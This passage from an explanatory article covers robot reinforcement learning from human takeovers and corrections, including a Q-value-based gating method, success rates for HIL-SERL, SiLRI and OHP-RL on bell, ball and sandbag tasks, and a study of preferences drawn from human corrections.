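If the person's action is worth 0.8 and the robot's 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the robot improves until its action is worth as much as the person's, the target falls to 0.5. It can't fall much further because success earns a reward of 1, so most Q-values differ by less than 1. Even if the robot's action were worth 1 more than the person's, the target would be 0.27. A separate training term lowers the gate in situations that the robot handles alone, so the person's influence can decrease further there.

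Mo and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that had to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag.

| Task | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press bell | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push ball | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move sandbag | 16% | 66% | 68% |

HIL-SERL had succeeded in every trial in many of its designers' tests, so its low scores here probably reflect different tasks and amounts of training. Such differences also make it hard to rank the newer systems. Q-OIL, BEE and OHP-RL each did better than older methods, but none of the papers compares its method with the other two.

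The preferences were not enough without the task's own reward. When the researchers removed the part of the policy's training based on this reward, success with the bell fell to 34%. Success was 76% with a gate fixed at 0.5. The trained gate also averaged about 0.5, but was higher near the bell, where a sideways approach could knock it over.

Mo and colleagues also tested less precise corrections. In the main sandbag test, the person moved the arm to a position near the right path, but in the second version they only moved it away from danger. Success fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI, which is designed to stay close to the human action. Treating this kind of correction as a preference seems to suit it better than copying it, because moving away from danger is better than continuing towards it but doesn't complete the task.

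Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, found that the robot's behaviour before a takeover also contains useful preferences. In 876 corrections from 120 people, comparing each correction with the movement it replaced was particularly useful for working out the person's goal. Comparing the robot's earlier positions with one another was better for predicting when people would step in. The study didn't train a robot on these preferences, so their effect on learning remains untested.
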